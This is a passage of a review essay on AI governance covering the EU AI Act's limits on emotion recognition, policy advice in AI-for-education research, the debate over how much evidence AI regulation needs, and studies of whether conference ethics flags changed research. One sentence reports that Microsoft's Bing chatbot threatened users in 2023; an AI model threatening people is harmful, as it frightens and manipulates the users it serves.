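EU lawmakers were much more sceptical of a related technology, emotion recognition. Papers on it often present software that assigns labels such as "angry" or "happy" to photographs of faces. The benchmark score usually measures how often the software agrees with the labels people gave the same photographs. It doesn't measure what the person in the photograph felt, so a system could score 100% and still be wrong about everyone's emotions.

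The AI Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers explain their reasons. In recital 44 they express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems meant to identify emotions. They point out that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and list the systems' main shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability".

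*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and other psychologists and computer scientists, identified almost exactly those shortcomings. It examined the evidence on facial expressions and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often don't scowl and scowling people often aren't angry. The recital cites no source, so we can't be certain that its wording came from the review. If it did, the research shaped a major law without producing a policy citation.

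The review is also a different kind of paper from the ones whose claims lawmakers rejected. The objection applied to an assumption behind all of these classifiers, so lawmakers didn't have to decide whether one was more accurate than another. A policymaker who had read only machine learning papers might never have come across this objection.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows it elsewhere under strict rules. Scientific doubt alone can't explain this limit, because the same doubts apply in other settings, such as shops. Lawmakers also pointed to the power that employers and schools have over people, which explains why the ban covers only workplaces and schools. The Act doesn't ban lie detectors at the border either, but it classes "polygraphs or similar tools" used by immigration authorities as high-risk, so they must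 meet requirements on matters such as testing and human oversight.

### Promises of policy advice

Some researchers had warned about emotion recognition in schools before the ban. Tran, Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, cite a 2020 paper by McStay that questioned whether software could validly measure pupils' emotional skills from their faces, and a 2023 paper by Atabey and Scarff arguing that emotional AI in education conflicts with the fairness principle in EU data protection law. (The first author of this review is not the Tran who studied public comments.)

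Tran, Liu and Nguyen reviewed 65 peer-reviewed studies of AI tools for social-emotional learning to see what researchers tell policymakers. Social-emotional learning is the teaching of skills such as managing emotions and getting on with others, and the tools include chatbots, toys and emotion recognition. They found that 47 of the studies (72%) contained no implications for policy, and half of the other 18 made only one policy claim each.

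Tran, Liu and Nguyen also noticed papers that promised policy implications in the introduction or in a required impact statement and then gave none. They don't name these papers or say how many there were. They think authors write these passages to satisfy editors and reviewers. An official who searched for "policy" would find such a paper but nothing in it to use.

Policy implications appeared in 16 of the 35 journal papers but only one of the 30 conference papers. (These add up to 17, but the review's total is 18.) The researchers suspect that conferences reward technical novelty over policy. But the type of study could explain much of the gap. Only two of the 39 papers that developed or tested a tool had policy implications, compared with ten of the 12 based on surveys or interviews. If conferences publish more such tool papers, fewer of their papers would discuss policy even if reviewers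 had no preference for technical novelty. The review doesn't separate the two explanations.

The advice that did appear was forceful but vague. The 18 papers contained 31 policy claims, and 24 of these used words such as "must" or "need to". Four claims did not make clear who should act, and very few specified where or when the advice applied. Without such details, a ministry can't do much with a statement that policymakers must address ethics.

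Tran, Liu and Nguyen call the missing advice a "policy deficit" and want journals to require a section on policy and practice. This would add text but might not improve the advice. A researcher who has tested a chatbot on one class of children may have no basis for telling a government what to do, and saying nothing is more honest than adding a recommendation. They also suggest using terms such as "regulatory framework" to show officials that a paper is relevant, but this could make empty promises easier to find. Their suggestion that authors match the strength of their wording to the strength of their evidence is more useful, because it would rule out most of those 24 commands if the evidence behind them is thin.

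### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

In debates about AI law, people often disagree more about how much evidence a government needs before acting than about what a paper found. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Several prominent people have argued that AI regulation should wait for more evidence. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, and wrote that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, an investor in AI companies, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood AI's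 marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued more cautiously that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want "highly committal policy". That leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. The case for the high standard is that a mistaken ban can be harmful and hard to undo, and that forecasts about a new technology are often wrong.

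Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the information governments need and have little reason to publish it. If lawmakers wait for proof of harm before requiring disclosure, companies can withhold that proof. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

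They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what they can measure, which favours benchmark scores over slow effects on society, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. They cite the Birhane study to show that AI researchers care more about performance than about people's rights. The study is reasonable evidence about what researchers choose to mention in their papers, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong.

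Their argument rests mainly on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

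This brings Casper and colleagues closer to Bommasani's group than the tone of their paper suggests, since neither side wants drastic rules based on weak evidence. The two sides still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues are convincing about registration, which at worst creates some unnecessary paperwork, but less so about independent risk assessments, which cost more and require skilled assessors. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, but that doesn't help a smaller company that hasn't.

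Another objection to process rules is that they lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is their best reply, because someone who wants decisions based on evidence has little reason to object to collecting it.

Their weakest argument is by association. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with statements by people who defended tobacco and fossil fuels, and point out that five of Bommasani's 16 co-authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Policymakers should know about such ties, and the tobacco industry did use demands for proof to delay regulation. But neither fact shows that a particular demand for proof is unreasonable.

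In the study of public comments, those from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of equal length. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But the business category includes every business that commented, not only those that made such calls, and a firm may reasonably rely on its own experience instead of citing sources.

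The drug-discovery paper shows how the distinction could work in practice. One computer experiment is too little evidence to justify banning software that also helps chemists find medicines, but it is enough to justify asking companies that build such software to assess whether it could be used to design poisons and to report what they find.

Both sides of this debate focus mostly on evidence of harm, but claims of benefit need the same scrutiny when public money depends on them, as iBorderCtrl shows. A government that wants proof of harm before it regulates a lie detector should also get proof that the device works before advertising it.

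In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. All three measures closely resemble goals on Casper and colleagues' list.

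## Did required reflection change the research or only the writing?

The evidence so far suggests that required reflection mostly changed the writing. After a reviewer raises an ethical concern, authors more often edit the paper or do nothing than change their data, experiments or release plans. The best evidence comes from comparing papers before and after an ethics flag, which shows what authors did. Evidence about why they did it, and about whether writing an impact statement ever changes a project, comes from small surveys and interviews in which researchers describe their own behaviour.

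### What authors did after an ethics flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR. The team chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

A study of 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. Reviewers have no power over a paper once it has left the process, so these papers are a good test of whether the criticism persuaded the authors.

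Nishi and colleagues searched an open index of research for later versions by title, surname and distinctive terms from the abstract, which produced 6,618 candidates. They read the 601 best matches alongside the original papers and concluded that 446 were the same project. For each of these, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
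|---|---|---|
| None that the coders could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical (limitations, harms or claims) | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures (such as consent, access or release) | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods (such as data, models or experiments) | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows are changes to the research and total 76 papers, or 17%. Their authors added safety tests, removed details that identified people, obtained consent or restricted access to data, among other things.

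Suppose a reviewer of the invented face-matching paper objects that nobody in the photographs agreed to be included. Adding a sentence that admits this would be a rhetorical change, while replacing the photographs with pictures of volunteers who consented would change both the methods and procedures.

Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. They also had to rely on what the papers said, so they would have missed a safeguard that authors adopted but didn't mention, and credited one that authors described but never used.

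### Concessions that disappear

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Eleven had an apparent research change, six had authors who were already following the practice in question, and eight had no apparent change. These counts can't show how common each kind is, because the team picked the papers for variety.

Authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, then left the concession out of the next version. They plausibly did this because a concession can help while reviewers can still raise their scores, but no longer helps after a rejection. Nishi and colleagues don't count how often this happened. Some authors may also have cut a promised paragraph because their next venue had a tighter page limit.

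Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical problems. In one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author trying to get the paper accepted elsewhere would sensibly start with the objections behind the low scores.

Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three responded. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics. The second removed the part reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, but still thought the main criticism was about presentation. The third, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", rewrote the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results almost untouched.

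Three volunteers can't represent the field, but two of them rewrote their introductions, where application claims usually appear. Peer review may therefore affect application claims more than it affects research, even when ethics isn't the reason for the rewriting.

### Why the real rate could be anywhere from 4% to 80%

Nishi and colleagues couldn't trace 1,411 of the 1,857 flagged papers. If none of those projects changed, flagging led to a research change for 76 papers, or 4%. If researchers dropped all 1,411 projects because of the flag, and dropping a project counts as a research change, the total is 1,487, or 80%.

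Neither extreme is believable. The true figure is probably much closer to 4%, because authors abandon rejected papers for many ordinary reasons and most reviewers in the 25 histories objected to something else. But the 17% covers only the papers Nishi and colleagues could trace. They acknowledge that they may have missed authors who gave up a project because of a flag, which would be the biggest change to the research.

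Some of the 76 changes would have happened without a flag. Authors who spend another six months on a project often add tests or clean up their data. To isolate the flag's effect, someone would have to compare these papers with similar ones that reviewers didn't flag.

That comparison might be easier than it sounds, because luck plays a large part in which papers reviewers flag. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. There should therefore be many unflagged papers with much the same problems as the flagged ones.

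Another possible weakness is that some of the later versions may have been posted before the reviews, and so couldn't respond to them, because authors often post a preprint around the time they submit a paper. Nishi and colleagues took publication year into account when ranking candidates, but they don't explain how they ruled out such preprints. Any they missed would make authors look less willing to revise than they were.

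Nishi and colleagues also studied flags rather than written statements. Suppose the face-matching authors realise, while writing their impact statement, that their demo would help stalkers, and decide not to release it. If this satisfies every reviewer, nobody flags the paper and it never enters the data. Required reflection could have worked in that case without the study being able to detect it.

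### Some flags call for no change

A flag is one reviewer's suspicion and may be wrong. In 2021, NeurIPS got two ethics reviews for each of 202 flagged papers. Figures from Bengio and colleagues imply that both ethics reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% of them. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the authors presented their results badly.

If the same share of ICLR flags were mistaken, about 290 of the 446 traced papers would have had a real problem. Even if all 76 research changes were in that group, the rate of research changes would rise only to about 26%. Mistaken flags can therefore explain some but not most of the inaction.

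Reviewers also often ask only for more text. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021, nearly all of them accepted. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 64 reviews (67%) and removing something in only six (6%). In 49 reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked authors to do something about it. One reviewer told the authors that they didn't have to "fix" the concerns but should be able to discuss them.

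Authors who follow such advice make a rhetorical change because the reviewer asked for one. Nishi and colleagues don't separate these authors from those who answered a request for new data with a new paragraph, so some of the 153 rhetorical changes they counted may fully comply with the reviewer's request. The other 217 papers are harder to excuse, since their authors apparently didn't add a paragraph at all.

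### What conferences could demand

Authors cooperate more when the conference can still reject their papers. In 2020, NeurIPS sent its ethics advisers only the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews, 13 in total. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statement or remove a problematic dataset. In an account reproduced by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the organisers attributed the four rejections to ethical considerations. Removing a dataset changes the research, but neither source gives the number of authors who had to do so.

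A year later, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers arranged ethics reviews even for papers with little chance of acceptance, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". They conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in. They rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds, because they thought its authors couldn't make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

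Conditions for accepting a paper don't always change the research. In 2021, the organisers of NAACL, a language processing conference, accepted seven papers conditionally. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of the conditions included clarifying how the researchers had handled research on people. This helps readers judge the study, but it happens after the study is finished.

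Authors' replies also suggest that they are more attentive to ethics reviews when publication is within reach. They answered 56 of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read (58%), and whenever they answered, they were open to at least some of the suggestions. They answered 31% of all 452 ethics reviews that NeurIPS received that year. Authors could already see their technical scores, so many who didn't reply had probably given up on the paper.

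Authors may have given little thought to a choice that reviewers object to. In one reply to reviewers, a paper's authors agreed to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and explained that they had picked it "simply because" an earlier paper had used it.

The small fall in the share of papers flagged for ethics concerns at NeurIPS in 2023 is weak evidence that anyone's research improved. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers had flagged 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% the year before, and the organisers thought researchers were starting to take ethics more seriously. But the organisers had also changed the form, so that reviewers of main-track papers had to specify the kind of concern. In 2022, reviewers had left this blank for 80 of the 362 flagged main-track papers, and they might not have flagged some of those papers under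 the new rule. Flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 to 122 over the same period.

### What researchers say they do

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the original NeurIPS impact statement requirement. Of these, 37 had submitted a paper. Most of the 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters believed the statement had played no part in the decision on their paper.

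Some respondents found the exercise worthwhile, and one said it "forces researchers to reflect". Another objected, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." A third expected the statements to become "pro forma with time". That description fits the passage that later appeared almost unchanged in one speech system's paper and then the next.

The survey is small and the respondents volunteered, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions. It also covered how authors wrote the statement and what they thought of the rule, not whether they had changed their project. But two hours just before a deadline is too little time to redesign an experiment, though it is enough to write a paragraph.

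*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers think about unintended consequences in general. It drew on interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so unprompted. They thought about harm when required to, for example by a grant application, an ethics application or a conference statement.

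Some researchers relied on their university's institutional review board, which checks research on human participants. This was a mistake because American rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying research. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because the work "is kind of why they were funding us".

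Experience influenced the researchers' decisions more than forms did. Of the 20 researchers, 18 had seen their own work have unintended consequences, and 13 of the 18 described how this had affected later decisions. Three had dropped a project or an idea, and others had adjusted a project, found a new topic or brought in an expert. One changed topics after Reddit users raised something about the research that the researcher hadn't considered.

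This suggests that outsiders can influence research by reacting to it, perhaps more than conferences do by requiring a statement. The evidence is only what people remember about their own careers, and public embarrassment is easier to remember than filling out a form. The DeepCom case fits this explanation, since the researchers rewrote their stated purpose at about the time critics attacked it, but the reported changes were only to the text.

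Researchers in companies gave similar accounts. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 of them for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. (This is Wesley Deng, not the Deng of the editorial on medical AI.) Sixteen said they started thinking about the impact statement only when the paper deadline was near. All but two confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants.

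Many researchers left the question of harm to their company's product teams, which sometimes went ahead before it was answered. By the time one researcher's paper on an image-description model's limitations came out, the product team had already built the work into new features. Another researcher worried about people under 18 misusing a face-swapping system but kept quiet, not wanting to be "a buzz killer" in front of an excited manager. This researcher had thought about harm without a form requiring it, and lacked only a safe way to act on the concern.

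Deng, Barocas and Vaughan then designed a longer assessment for researchers to use during a project and tried it on 15 interns at a technology company. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 of them went back to it at least once during the week. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm but planned to change the design after filling in the assessment. Twelve of the 15 projects were still in their early or middle stages, so they could still be changed, but the trial ended before anyone could see whether they were.

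### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried requiring reflection before research starts. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, which covers grants from the university's AI institute. Researchers can't receive the money until they complete the review.

Applicants write a statement of at least a page about their project's risks to society, the principles that people in their field should follow to reduce them, and how their own design puts those principles into practice. The institute first decides which proposals deserve funding on scientific grounds. Two members of a panel that includes philosophers, sociologists, doctors and computer scientists then read each of those proposals and its statement. The panel can let a proposal through with comments, ask for a response or, as a last resort, recommend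 that the institute not fund the project.

In the first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whose data would be used to train the tutors, whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether a system designed to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them on diverse groups of students. If they kept these promises, both would count as changes to the research.

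Another team wanted to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After a discussion with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project. The panel reviewed the project early and controlled its funding, but it accepted this promise, which Nishi and colleagues would probably have classed as rhetorical.

In a survey of researchers on the 35 small projects, 58% said that the review had influenced their project's design. This figure isn't comparable to the 17% at ICLR, because researchers can truthfully report being influenced without having changed anything that a coder could find. When outside interviewers talked to 16 of the researchers, only four could name a concrete change. Six said that their projects were at too early a stage but expected the review to have an effect, five saw no effect, and one had already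 collected the data that worried the panel.

Four out of 16 is 25%, which isn't far from 17%, and the sample is tiny. But one of the four changes was large. A team studying how buildings affect well-being said it might reorganise the whole project around privacy. Such a change is hard to imagine at a conference, because the project is already finished by then.

The survey result is also uncertain. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which accounts for sampling error but not for the 12 projects that didn't respond. If the review influenced none of those, the share of projects it influenced would fall to roughly 38%. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and all respondents were describing their own behaviour to the university that had funded them. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how these researchers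 would have behaved without the review.

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI, the institute that awards the grants. Many of those projects must have produced papers by now. Someone could compare the papers with the promises in the proposals, much as Nishi and colleagues compared submissions with resubmissions.

### Timing or leverage?

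Stanford's review comes early and controls funding, while an ICLR flag comes late and carries no leverage once the paper is rejected. Either difference, or self-selection, could explain why Stanford's researchers seem more willing to change. No study has varied timing and leverage separately at Stanford, but a few other cases help separate their effects.

The conditional acceptances at NeurIPS came late, but the organisers could still refuse to publish, and in 2021 they were satisfied with all eight papers. Such leverage can evidently work on finished research if the requested changes are feasible. For the one rejected paper, there was too little time to make them. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the data faced the same limit, even though the panel controlled the grant.

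Timing thus seems to determine what researchers can still change, and the leverage of whoever requires the reflection seems to determine whether they make the effort. A conference has the most leverage over papers it is about to accept and almost none over those it rejects, which are most of its submissions. A funder has leverage over everyone it funds, at a time when they can still choose other data.

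What reviewers ask also matters. In Stanford's early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, as NeurIPS authors have done. The panel then required them to explain how they would reduce the risk. A conference could ask the same question, but for many authors it would be too late to reduce the risk.

Grant applications don't always prompt reflection on harm. The US National Science Foundation has asked researchers about broader impacts for much longer than NeurIPS has, and broader impacts are one of its two main criteria for awarding grants. But it asks chiefly how the research will benefit society. Prunkl and colleagues report that some scientists welcome the requirement as a prompt to reflect, while others find it confusing or burdensome and complain that many of the statements are poor. One researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed said that applicants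 usually describe their impact in a positive light to win funding.

The rule therefore puts strong pressure on researchers, early on, to promise benefits, which may well encourage application claims. Britain's main research funder dropped a similar requirement, "Pathways to Impact", because it wanted researchers to build impact into the project instead of treating it as a separate task. The opinions that Prunkl and colleagues collect show how scientists feel about such rules, but not whether the rules led anyone to choose different research.

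A comparison of research topics before and after 2020 could test this for NeurIPS. If the impact statement steered people away from harmful work, the share of papers on subjects such as face recognition should have fallen faster there than at similar conferences without the rule. The cause would be hard to establish, because many researchers submit to several conferences and topics go out of fashion for other reasons. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko's figures for AI papers on arXiv, a rough guide to the wider field, show no clear trend in societal content between 2014 and 2024. A large effect on what the whole field writes about would be difficult to reconcile with those figures, though they don't test the rule itself.

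### Were the statements meant to change research?

Defenders of impact statements can reply that the statements had purposes beyond changing the current project. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, say that the conference introduced ethics review to make authors and reviewers more aware of ethics, which they hoped would improve research practice overall. Prunkl and colleagues hoped a generation of researchers would learn to think about impact and choose their later projects accordingly. They also wanted the statements to inform policymakers.

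On this view, following one paper to its next submission is too narrow a test, because a researcher may leave a finished paper unchanged after a flag but plan the next project differently. Some researchers report something like this. One at Stanford said the review had "started that spark" of interest in research ethics. Ashurst and colleagues found that some of the 2020 authors had investigated ethical issues thoroughly, and warn against judging the idea by its first year.

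This is a reasonable defence, but awareness should eventually change what people do. Do and colleagues published their interviews three years after the NeurIPS requirement began, and the researchers they interviewed still didn't think about harm until they had to fill in a form. These researchers already believed the subject was important, so a lack of awareness may not be the problem. A better test would follow authors instead of papers, and check whether flagged authors make safer choices in their next project than similar authors who haven't been flagged.

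The case for informing outsiders is stronger in one respect, because a change in wording may be the one that matters for a reporter or a legislative aide. If a reviewer gets the face-matching authors to replace "useful for finding missing persons" with "could one day help", the method stays the same, but the abstract is much less likely to mislead. Nishi and colleagues count changes to claims, limitations and harms together, so their figures don't show how many authors toned down a claim.

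However, rewording a paper, even to express regret, doesn't help people whose pictures are in a dataset without their permission. Whether rewording is enough depends on whether the problem was in the writing or in the research.

### Carrying flags forward and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then look at the new version without the ordinary reviewers or area chair learning about the earlier review.

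The duplicate reviews at NeurIPS support this proposal. Of the 23 papers that one committee flagged, the other flagged only three. If a new conference behaves like a second committee, a flagged paper resubmitted unchanged has about a seven-in-eight chance of avoiding another flag.

Many flags are mistaken, and if they were carried forward, the authors would have to keep answering them. A sensible compromise would be to carry a flag forward only if an ethics reviewer had upheld it. This would also save work, because two ethics reviews for each of ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers in 2026 would already take 440 volunteers at five papers each, before any old flags were added.

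Disclosure would also depend on authors' honesty. Another conference could check ICLR's reviews, which are public, but couldn't easily check a rejection from NeurIPS or ICML. Authors could also avoid the rule by submitting to a conference that hadn't adopted it, or by leaving the paper online as a preprint. The proposal would still be worth trying among the three big conferences, because it would restore some of the leverage that reviewers lose when they reject a paper.

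Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission before authors can submit the full paper. This deals with the timing problem but would be much harder to run. NeurIPS received 13,321 submissions in 2023, while Stanford's panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. Many authors don't know which conference they will submit to when they start a project, and some might refuse to describe unfinished work. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan had trouble recruiting full-time researchers for their trial, partly because the researchers feared that competitors would publish their ideas first.

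Funders and universities are better placed to review projects early, since researchers already send them plans. But they wouldn't reach everyone, because companies can pay for research without applying to anybody. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one author from a company. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting something their researchers need, such as permission to hire an intern.

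Conferences can find some problems without relying on flags or early plans. Late in the 2021 review, the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and found papers that reviewers had failed to flag. Bengio and colleagues recommended that later organisers run such searches routinely. These searches take little effort and apply equally to every author. Organisers can run them on the day papers arrive, which gives authors several months to replace the data and repeat the experiments.
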